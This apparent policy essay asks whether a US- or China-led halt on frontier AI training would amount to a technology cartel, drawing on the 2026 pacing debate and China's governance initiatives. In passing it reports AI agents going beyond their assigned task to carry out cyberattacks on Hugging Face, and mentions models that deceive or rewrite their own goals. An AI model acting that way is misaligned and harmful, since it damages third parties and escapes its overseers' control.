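# Would an AI halt led by today's leaders be a technology cartel? The charge, its precedents and possible answers

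## What an AI halt would stop, and what the cartel charge says

An AI halt is an agreement among states to stop training general-purpose AI models more capable than those that already exist. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier AI. The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI by a wide margin, so proposals for a halt tend to begin with one or both of them and bring in other states later.

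The cartel charge is an objection to that order of events, and it does not depend on whether AI is dangerous. Critics argue that if the leading states agree to stop, they will stay ahead, because they already have a valuable technology that everyone else would have promised not to build.

### What a halt would forbid, and what it would leave alone

Developers train a model by running data through it and adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Halt proposals set their limits in FLOP because capability has risen with training compute for more than a decade, and because an inspector can count operations more easily than predict how capable a model will be.

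Two published proposals show what a halt might forbid. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would forbid training any general system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, unless its developers could guarantee its safety. One of the group's tests for "more powerful" is a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* puts the treaty's limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's threshold, and adds restrictions on research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because such advances would let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

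Both lines sit below today's frontier. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A newcomer who repeated one of those training runs would break either rule, while the firms that did it earlier would keep the models they trained. Much of the cartel charge starts from this difference in treatment.

The arithmetic runs on specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, can supply. Most plans for a halt rely on watching or restricting chips, because a supply chain with so few firms is harder to copy and hide than software. Drafters measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip with three to ten times the capacity of most home computers.

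Permitted AI tools would include models that already exist and narrow systems built for a particular job. MIRI says its draft would allow AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and PauseAI gives the example of image recognition that finds cancers. Some existing models are open-weight, meaning the developer has published the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without permission. No treaty could recall copies of these models, but a halt would end the supply of better ones, and a country with no frontier developer of its own may depend on that supply more than the leading states do.

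A halt is also different from a slowdown, which has had far more attention in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed that developers "pace" their progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* points out that his plan does not involve halting model training. He has since argued against a halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Most of what critics said that autumn about American motives was therefore about a proposal milder than a halt.

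### Why its advocates want one

Advocates of a halt mainly fear a loss of control, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend and is capable enough to stop them from correcting it. MIRI holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Advocates also fear that people will misuse AI. Amodei opposes a halt but shares much of the worry behind it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism alongside loss of control.

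The evidence so far is of smaller harms. In the incident that Amodei cites, AI agents from OpenAI went beyond their assigned task and carried out cyberattacks against the AI company Hugging Face. He expects that within six to twelve months, more capable agents of this sort could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would still fall far short of human extinction, and supporters and opponents of a halt disagree, roughly, over whether such damage is an early sign of it.

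Even if the advocates are right about the danger, it does not follow that any single country should stop. PauseAI wants individual countries, starting with the United States, to pause at once, but concedes that nobody can expect them to give up a competitive advantage for long while others continue. MIRI calls this a coordination problem, since nobody gains from a machine that escapes control, but AI has real benefits and no state wants to fall behind its rivals. Both propose an agreement that eventually covers every country. The states that begin the halt, or the halt coalition, would have to persuade or pressure the rest, and MIRI's draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

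### What makes a cartel, and what changes with a technology

In economics, a cartel is a group of sellers who would otherwise compete but agree to restrict supply. When sellers compete, they undercut one another until the price falls close to cost. If they all cut output instead, the price rises and they can make more money. For example, if halving output triples the price, revenue rises by half while costs fall. Cartels are fragile because each member could earn more by secretly selling beyond its share, and because high prices attract new sellers. Cartels that last usually have some way to monitor their members and keep newcomers out.

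Like a cartel, a halt needs to inspect its members and put pressure on outsiders, but for a different reason: one careless developer anywhere could defeat its purpose. An observer can't tell from these measures alone whether they serve safety or profit.

The comparison is looser in other respects. An oil cartel holds back oil that its members could pump tomorrow. Under a halt, the leading firms could keep selling their existing models to any number of customers. They would hold back the next generation of models, and would have to do without it themselves. A halt would therefore reward its founders as a cartel does only if they value keeping their present lead more than what they expected to gain by carrying on, so a state confident of winning the race outright would lose by joining.

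Unlike ownership of an oil field, a lead in technology tends to erode as rivals copy, recruit, buy the same equipment and catch up. A halt can therefore benefit whoever is ahead even if no price changes. The main benefit is strategic rather than commercial. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei compares a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind to an army of Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. If he is even roughly right, a government that is behind will care much more about its strategic position than about the price of an AI subscription.

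People who begin a halt because they fear for human survival could still end up with the profits of a cartel. Critics often question the motives behind a halt. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that evidence and market forces, not powerful figures with vested interests, should set the pace of AI. But it is better to examine a halt's effects, because motives are hard to establish and a state shut out of a technology bears the same loss whatever the halt's founders had in mind.

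### Three claims inside the charge

People who make the charge tend to combine several complaints. In September 2026 the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, put nearly all of them into one sentence about Amodei's slowdown. The sentence, which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accuses the Americans of curbing China's AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", upholding Washington's hegemony, and excluding China from the global governance of AI. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

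The **lock-in** charge is that a halt freezes a lead that would otherwise have shrunk or passed to someone else. Testing this requires a comparison with what would have happened without a halt, and observers disagree about that. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Chinese experts see American anxiety about a closing gap. Alberto, an independent commentator, thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the West's position. The charge holds only if the Chinese experts are right, because a halt while the gap is closing deprives the follower of a chance to catch up. If the gap is widening, a halt keeps the follower from falling further behind, and the leader makes the concession.

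The charge of **unequal rules** is that the halt binds others more tightly than its founders. Readers can check much of this in the halt's text, by looking at who must accept inspectors, who may keep which chips and who gets exceptions. The usual comparison is the 1968 nuclear nonproliferation treaty, which openly gives five nuclear-armed states different duties from the rest. A halt could give every state the same duties and still burden some more than others. For example, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would apply to every state, but it would be the least burden to one whose firms have already trained models far above it.

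**Other states have no say.** They did not write the rules and cannot change them. The evidence is who sits on the governing body, who holds a veto, and whether a state that joins late gets the same vote as a founder. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 scholarly works, Hatz (2025) found a related worry that governing AI through a club of technologically advanced states could divide the world into tiers. Critics have said the same of the nuclear regime.

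One part of the cartel charge can be true of a halt when another is not. PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign its treaty, which would go some way towards giving others a say, but a universal treaty could freeze the existing ranking as firmly as a private deal. Two powers could also, without consulting other countries, impose a halt that left most of them safer and no poorer. Those countries could still reasonably resent it. Anyone answering the charge therefore has to specify which claim they are answering. More access to AI tools, for example, would not by itself give a government the vote it wanted.

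### A halt by democracies, or a halt by Washington and Beijing

How strong the charge is depends on who the founders are, and the debate often merges two quite different groups.

One is a coalition of Western or democratic states. Amodei gives the clearest account of it, although he has pacing in mind, not a halt. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny both to adversaries. The incentive to join would grow over time until, ideally, the whole world had joined. "Chips for Peace", by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and summarised by Hatz, proposes a similar structure in which members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict essential inputs to states that stay out.

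If a coalition of this kind declared a halt, China would make the charge first, and it would hardly need to prove that the coalition intended to stay ahead. Amodei titles his section on the subject "Securing leadership by democracies" and credits American export controls with a major part in the American lead. He defends the lead as a protection, since AI in the hands of an autocracy could make repression permanent. That is a serious argument, but it justifies the advantage without denying it, and it is unlikely to persuade the governments it describes. In an article quoted in The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, already writes that some countries use their accumulated advantage in AI to restrict others' access to advanced technology in the name of national security.

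The United States and China could instead lead a halt together. MIRI's draft proposes this, with a governing council that would consist of those two states at first, and perhaps permanently. China could then no longer say that others had written the rules without it, or that the rules bound it more tightly than they bound the United States. It could still complain that the halt locked it into second place, if it believed it had been catching up.

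The non-leading states, including US allies, would take over the remaining claims. A country such as France or India, which has its own developers and some hope of reaching the frontier, would lose that hope. A country with no AI programme would lose little it could have built, and would worry more about the terms on which the two founders let it use permitted AI tools. For both kinds of country, the complaint about having no say would be strongest in this case, because the only two states able to check each other would be on the same side.

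So far, critics have aimed the charge mostly at American-led plans. Predicting what other governments would say about a joint American and Chinese halt therefore involves some guesswork, and the nuclear treaties are the best guide.

### Where things stand in late 2026

No halt is in force, and neither Washington nor Beijing has announced talks on one. Both have rejected even a general slowdown. President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry responded to September's call for a slowdown by warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. The two governments did agree that month to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits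 of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to cover how to test models before release and how to keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not name a halt among the subjects. By early December the status of the dialogue was unclear, Kanchwala reports. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Her party takes control of both chambers in January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House could respond coolly to any AI bill it passes.

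## The September 2026 call to slow frontier AI, and Beijing's answer

The cartel charge has been argued most fully about a plan to slow AI development, not stop it. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed it the same day. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that as late as January, Amodei had thought a slowdown fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he thought it possible, but the same worry led him to limit how far democracies should slow, and the charge against him rests largely on that limit.

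### The plan and its limit

Amodei says the Hugging Face attack and recursive self-improvement convinced him. He believes recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone very effectively, and researchers would have learned little from studying them longer. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two to study them before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

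His plan has three steps, though he does not insist on their order. First, each frontier company would let a team of outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as an employee. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

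The agreement among companies is the part closest to a cartel in the ordinary legal sense. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, which is presumably why Amodei concedes that some forms of this coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei argues democracies can slow down only by the lead American companies hold over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Bessent that this would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He expects those projects to risk losing control of their AI in ways that American companies are taking care to prevent. Even if nothing went wrong, he thinks China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven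 drones.

He therefore asks Washington to protect the lead by blocking sales of advanced AI chips to China, cracking down on chip smuggling and acting against "unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The Indian Express reports that he also wants restrictions on chipmaking equipment and better protection against the theft of models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which gives a developer some of the stronger model's ability without the expense of creating it. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but American officials and developers have accused Chinese firms of distilling other companies' models without permission.

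### Slowing down without losing the lead

A slowdown by itself shrinks the leader's lead. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and take six months longer than planned over their next models. If Chinese companies carry on as before, the lead falls to three months. But if export controls and a block on distillation delay the Chinese companies by six months too, the lead is still nine months, and the Americans have had extra time for safety work without giving up any strategic advantage. The sums are crude, because progress does not run at a steady rate, but they show how the controls turn a slowdown from a concession into something much more like a freeze of the existing lead.

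Amodei more or less says so when he writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He wrote this to reassure American readers, but a Chinese critic could quote the same words against him.

The lead is also too short to allow the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei hopes for. In his November sequel he puts American labs rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Under his own rule, democracies acting alone could therefore usually slow by no more than a year, which would use up the whole lead. To gain more time, they would have to hold China back or reach an agreement with it. This makes it hard to dismiss the requests about chips and distillation as an aside for hawks in Congress.

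There is a safety argument for holding China back. If a rival is likely to skip precautions, delaying its models delays the most dangerous ones. Amodei's theory of how to make AI safe also depends on careful developers being ahead. In the sequel, he argues that by showing that responsible practices are workable, a company encourages others to adopt them, and that this works better if the company is the leader, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. If he extends that reasoning to countries, he would want a lead even if no money were at stake.

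A purely precautionary argument justifies a lead only long enough to cover the safety work. Yet Amodei urged democracies to keep one "as large as possible", a phrase that NDTV says echoes the Biden administration. Anthropic takes the same position in a policy paper on the United States and China in 2028, where it says the task now is largely to avoid wasting an advantage, by choosing not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Bauschard also points out that nobody has said what the lead consists of. One country may have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, and a lead in September can be gone by October. If the permitted slowdown depends on this undefined lead, whoever judges its size also decides how much slowing is allowed, and in this plan the judge would be American.

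### What Beijing said in September

China's leaders had already acknowledged the danger. In June, Premier Li Qiang told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian that the world could not ignore "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* reports. He also said there could be serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace. Apart from the part about China, much of the speech was close to Amodei's own position. Beijing therefore had little reason to reject September's essay on the ground that AI was harmless.

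Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, gave the official reply on 14 September, warning against fearmongering and vicious competition. He was complaining about tone and rivalry, and stopped well short of accusing anyone of running a monopoly. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, came closer to that charge with his remark about countries that restrict others' access to technology.

The full accusation, which mentioned "regulatory monopolies" and Washington's hegemony, came from an editorial in the *Global Times*. Editorials in a state newspaper are a fair guide to what Beijing is content for people to hear, but they don't commit the government to anything. Alberto attributes the most often repeated phrase from the dispute, that the essay was a "Cold War playbook", to Xi Jinping, but it seems to have come from the *Global Times*. If Xi had said it, he would have found it much harder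 to sign up to a dialogue on AI later in the month.

Critics with no stake in China's AI industry also described Amodei's writing in Cold War terms. In June, the Western technology site The Decoder had already covered an earlier essay under the headline *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Five days after the September essay, Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it, and pointed out that he had just told CBS News he held "a hawkish position on China". That these critics reached the same conclusion doesn't make it right, but it is harder to dismiss as propaganda.

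On 16 September Chinese experts quoted by Qi went further. President Trump had rejected the slowdown by then, but the experts thought the apparent split among Americans was not real, because "slow down" and "no moratorium" were two ways of pursuing the same aim of keeping China behind. Their view of the aim has some support outside China. NDTV also finds that Trump and Amodei agree on the need to prevent China from catching up, even as Trump attacks Amodei.

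Their policies differ more than their aims, though, and in a direction the experts' theory doesn't predict. Trump has kept export controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, a less advanced one. Beijing has avoided buying it in order to develop its own industry. According to NDTV, his administration had so far held back from harsher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia and had not sanctioned Chinese firms over distillation. It had reason to be careful, because China can restrict the rare earths used in American missiles and drones. Amodei wants Washington to be stricter on all of these points. A Chinese lab that needs chips might therefore do better under Trump's policies than under Amodei's, even though Trump is the one who refuses to slow down.

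### Washington's opposite complaint

Trump objects that a slowdown would hand China the lead. He said the United States was ahead and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Mint's *'Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI'* reports that he also called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, has also argued that a pause would favour China, and Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

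The case against slowing down is better than the insults suggest. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counts. If AI is starting to build its successors, a small lead could also grow quickly, and a country that fell behind at the wrong moment might never recover. Someone who believes Amodei about recursive self-improvement therefore has more reason to fear losing a month than someone who doesn't.

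Trump and the *Global Times* can't both be right about the same slowdown. If only American firms slow down, Trump is right and China gains. If controls slow Chinese firms by at least as much, the *Global Times* is right and the American lead survives. Amodei's plan could turn out either way, depending on how well the controls work. Their record is mixed at best, since China has continued to narrow the gap in spite of them. If the controls are too weak, his plan would help China in practice, though it would still be fair to say that he had asked for the American lead to survive.

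American advocates of slowing down answer Trump by arguing that China would not gain, but this makes matters worse in Beijing. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose writers worry about AI risk, tells people who think China's progress rules out a slowdown that China could not keep up without American help. This implies that the United States can slow down without falling behind if it withdraws that help. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project, a group that produces forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI, says more bluntly that one reason for pacing at home is that it "would also slow down China", because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to use. These arguments reassure a worried senator, but a Chinese official reads them as a statement of intent to hold China back.

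The United States might escape this by restraining itself first. Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks the risk will stay high without many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead could cover, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate. Such a pause would be good evidence against the cartel charge because it would be expensive. But Lifland also proposes a fallback, which Beijing would know about from the start: if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America should resume as slowly as it could without losing, and meanwhile look for ways to slow China down.

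Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he worries that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it had little time left to act. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. On this view, even people who think the cartel charge is unfair have reason to answer it, because a government that believes the charge may act on it.

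### Where the text tells against the charge

The embedded evaluators are the best evidence in Amodei's favour. They would work inside American companies, starting with his own, and look for failings there, which would do nothing for a government bent on keeping China behind. They would mainly check whether a company does what it claims to do about safety, whereas a cartel's monitors check how much its members sell. By November Anthropic had begun working with them. Amodei's example is METR, an American organisation, so the arrangement would not in itself let Beijing see inside an American lab. But it would create the kind of inspection that a later agreement with China would need.

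Anthropic has also put itself at a disadvantage. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and put general releases of new frontier models on hold. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker notes that Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. A company that cuts its own output while a competitor expands resembles the victim of a failed cartel. One could reply that Anthropic hopes to make the disadvantage temporary by getting Congress to impose the same restraint on Google, and Amodei does ask for that.

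Some American critics make a commercial version of the charge, in which the outsiders are smaller firms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, complained in November that when rules are aimed at companies with large legal teams, the incumbents get to write them and "close the club behind them".

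Anthropic's earlier proposals help its case on this point. According to The Decoder, the framework Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Small startups would be exempt, and a challenger would face the rules only once it was big enough to compete at the frontier. That is late for a barrier to entry, but it is also when the incumbents would most want one.

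The offer of global coordination is weaker evidence. It does distinguish Amodei from Trump, and it contradicts the *Global Times* on one point, since a plan that ends in coordination with authoritarian governments doesn't exclude China from AI governance altogether. But China would join on terms that others had largely settled. Companies in democratic countries would set the common standards, and although Amodei allows the steps to overlap, he doesn't give Chinese companies a part in writing those standards. Most other countries wouldn't have a part either. Kumari, writing from New Delhi, argues that if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race, countries outside it could lose influence over the rules.

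The burdens are also unequal. The limits on pace would bind American and allied companies, at least at first, while the limits on chips and distillation would bind Chinese ones. Both sides would give something up, but only the Americans would have chosen to, and only they could stop when they thought the slowdown had gone far enough.

### The sequel and the Hong Kong forum

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, is mostly about American law. It proposes that Congress require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It also proposes that Congress pace the frontier in general and set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement in particular. Under the speed limit, a new frontier model could not work on improving its successors for 60 to 90 days, so that people had time to study it first. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care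 să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Anthropic has moved some of its engineers to safety and security work and plans to move another 100 employees. The company already applies a 14-day waiting period to its own models, with an exception for safety research.

Amodei does not retreat on China. He applauds the White House for setting up a channel with Beijing for reporting incidents, and restates his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which keeps September's pairing intact. On that wording, China would still not get the chips if it agreed to slow down. Readers in Beijing who had hoped for a reply to September's accusations would have found little there to change their minds. Lifland complains that the essay mentions international coordination only sparingly, as if a slowdown at home could make the risks very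 small without it.

The next Chinese response came within days, from experts at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. None of them spoke for the government, though one, Gao Wen, sits on a national advisory committee for AI strategy. Gao, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, argued that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. His main point was "Development is paramount", according to Kanchwala, who cites the *South China Morning Post*. Gong Ke's complaint about powerful figures with vested interests is close to Karpf's.

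Gao did accept limits on systems that could go beyond their original design or independently rewrite their own goals. Gong called for mandatory incident reports, and wanted the two governments to put their new reporting channel to use by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents a country must report. Anthropic's June framework would also require companies to report serious incidents, within 15 days. Gong cited civil aviation as an industry where strict safety rules and innovation coexist. Amodei had made a similar comparison six months earlier, when he offered the American aviation regulator as a model.

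Beijing could therefore accept much of Amodei's programme if someone else proposed it without the chip controls. The two governments have been slow to explore this. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI when Asia-Pacific leaders gathered in Shenzhen in November.

A halt would be harder to agree on than any of this. Gao rejected limits on progress as a whole. He would restrict systems only for what they might do, such as changing their own goals, whereas a cap on training compute restricts every large general-purpose model, however it behaves. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University and moderated the session, warned that developers might not see beforehand that a model was about to exceed its limits. If he is right, a rule like Gao's against systems that rewrite their goals might catch a dangerous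 one only after someone had trained it.

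## China's programme against technological hegemony and exclusive AI blocs

Beijing's objections are older than the slowdown dispute. Chen Yixin's article about countries that restrict others' access to technology became public on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay, so it can hardly have been a reply. Chen was repeating a position that China first set out in 2023 and has since taken to the United Nations, a new international organisation in Shanghai and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. Anyone who asks Beijing to agree to a halt will have to address that position as well as the question of how dangerous AI is.

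### From "exclusive groups" to "might makes right"

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Within a week, China's ambassador to the UN sent it to the Secretary-General in a letter, published as the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). In the initiative's best-known sentence, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) quotes both this and a demand for "equal rights" in developing AI, whatever a country's "size, strength or social system".

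China uses the words "social system" to object to any group that admits only democracies. Amodei's coalition of democracies is almost exactly what China said it opposed three years earlier.

The US Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to chips such as Nvidia's A800 and H800 the day before China's foreign ministry spoke about the initiative, according to International Business Times. Such a document takes longer than a day to draft, so it can't have been a response to those particular rules, but readers could easily have guessed that its criticism was aimed at the United States.

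China was open to rules on AI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) begins by acknowledging "unpredictable risks" and calls on countries to put equal emphasis on development and security. International Business Times reports that China also wanted a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, and supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

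The following year China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries get the skills, data and computers they need to use AI. Xi recalled in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xinhua, 2026) that the Assembly adopted it by consensus. Because the United States did not block that consensus, the text is unlikely to have accused it of monopoly. The resolution also committed richer states to little. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Secretary-General's later report on paying for capacity-building dealt with "voluntary financing options".

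The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 was more practical. Zeng and colleagues group it with China's earlier documents, which together cover technical supervision, the promotion of industry and international cooperation. Xi returned to the political argument a year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and asked other governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" to justify putting one country's security above everyone else's. He also warned against "new historical injustice in AI". He had opened with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, so he presumably meant that countries that came late to earlier technological revolutions should not be left out of this one.

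He was blunter at the BRICS summit in New Delhi that September. On the first day he complained of "unilateralism and power politics" and said that attempts at decoupling would fail, according to Global Times' *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session I* (2026). On the second he rejected the logic of "might makes right" and said that "international rules must be written by all countries" and must apply without double standards. He was speaking about international law in general, according to Xinhua's *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (2026), but he applied the same thinking to AI later in the speech. In the Chinese text he calls for a global AI governance framework, based on broad consensus, to be set up soon.

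Between 2023 and 2026, China made all three claims in the cartel charge with these phrases, though in general terms that were not about a halt. A group that obstructs others from developing AI locks in its lead, double standards are unequal rules, and a demand that all countries write the rules is a complaint about having no say.

Xi leaves the harshest criticism to others. The *Global Times* editorial accused Washington of hegemony, and Chen wrote of blacklists and "closed-source ecosystems" that sever global supply chains. In Shanghai, Xi named the United States when he recalled the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where scholars first proposed the idea of AI, but named no country when he complained about overstretched security. He had a reason for restraint in September, because he was due to visit the United States later that month. Restraint also means he could sign an agreement with Washington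 without having to take back an accusation.

### The offer of open models

Xi's main offer to the BRICS countries was open-source AI. Xinhua's *Highlights of Xi's remarks on BRICS cooperation* (2026) reports that China will take the lead in setting up a BRICS "AI open source community", support cooperation in developing and applying large language models, and hold seminars and training courses. The Chinese text calls the community a *zhuanqu*, or special zone, which sounds more like something managed than "community" does.

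With this offer, China responds to the complaint about exclusion by giving countries models they can use. A government that downloads an open-weight model can adapt it to local languages and keep using it if relations with the supplier worsen. Closed American models, which customers access over the internet, guarantee neither. The Business Times' *Xi pitches China-led open-source AI ecosystem at Brics summit amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the Chinese alternative is cheaper.

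It isn't clear how many BRICS members support Xi's AI proposals. Their joint declaration called for cooperation on access to AI resources but did not explicitly take up the proposals. ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) takes this as a sign that India and the United Arab Emirates have not fully embraced China's vision. That may be true, but the declaration came out on Saturday, and Xi announced the open-source community on Sunday. Diplomats usually settle such texts well beforehand, so the community may have been left out only because Xi proposed it too late. China will have a better opportunity to win support when it hosts the summit in 2027.

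### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded an institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed WAICO at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 but did not win formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

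Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela are founding members, along with ten African countries, including Ethiopia and Cameroon, and twelve Asian countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. No member of the European Union has joined. Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, which raises the membership from the often-repeated figure of 29 to at least 34.

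According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement establishes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. WAICO undertakes to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and works by "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit". It aims to promote cooperation on AI and to make the technology beneficial, safe and fair. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services as a further aim, and Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) mentions joint research.

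Xinhua's summary mentions no assembly, council or voting rule, which is a large omission for a body meant to give every country a voice. If each member had one vote, China would have one of at least 34, and the smaller states could outvote it. If WAICO decided by consensus, any member could block a decision, which would protect the small states but also give China a veto. If votes followed financial contributions, as they do at the World Bank, China could well dominate. A government needs to know the voting rule to judge whether WAICO would give it more say than an American-led coalition.

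Even under the most equal voting rule, China would have influence beyond its vote because it proposed the organisation, hosts it, and can supply models and training that few other members could match. When China first presented the plan, the diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said the body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Members with few specialists would find it hard to challenge a Chinese draft of those guidelines.

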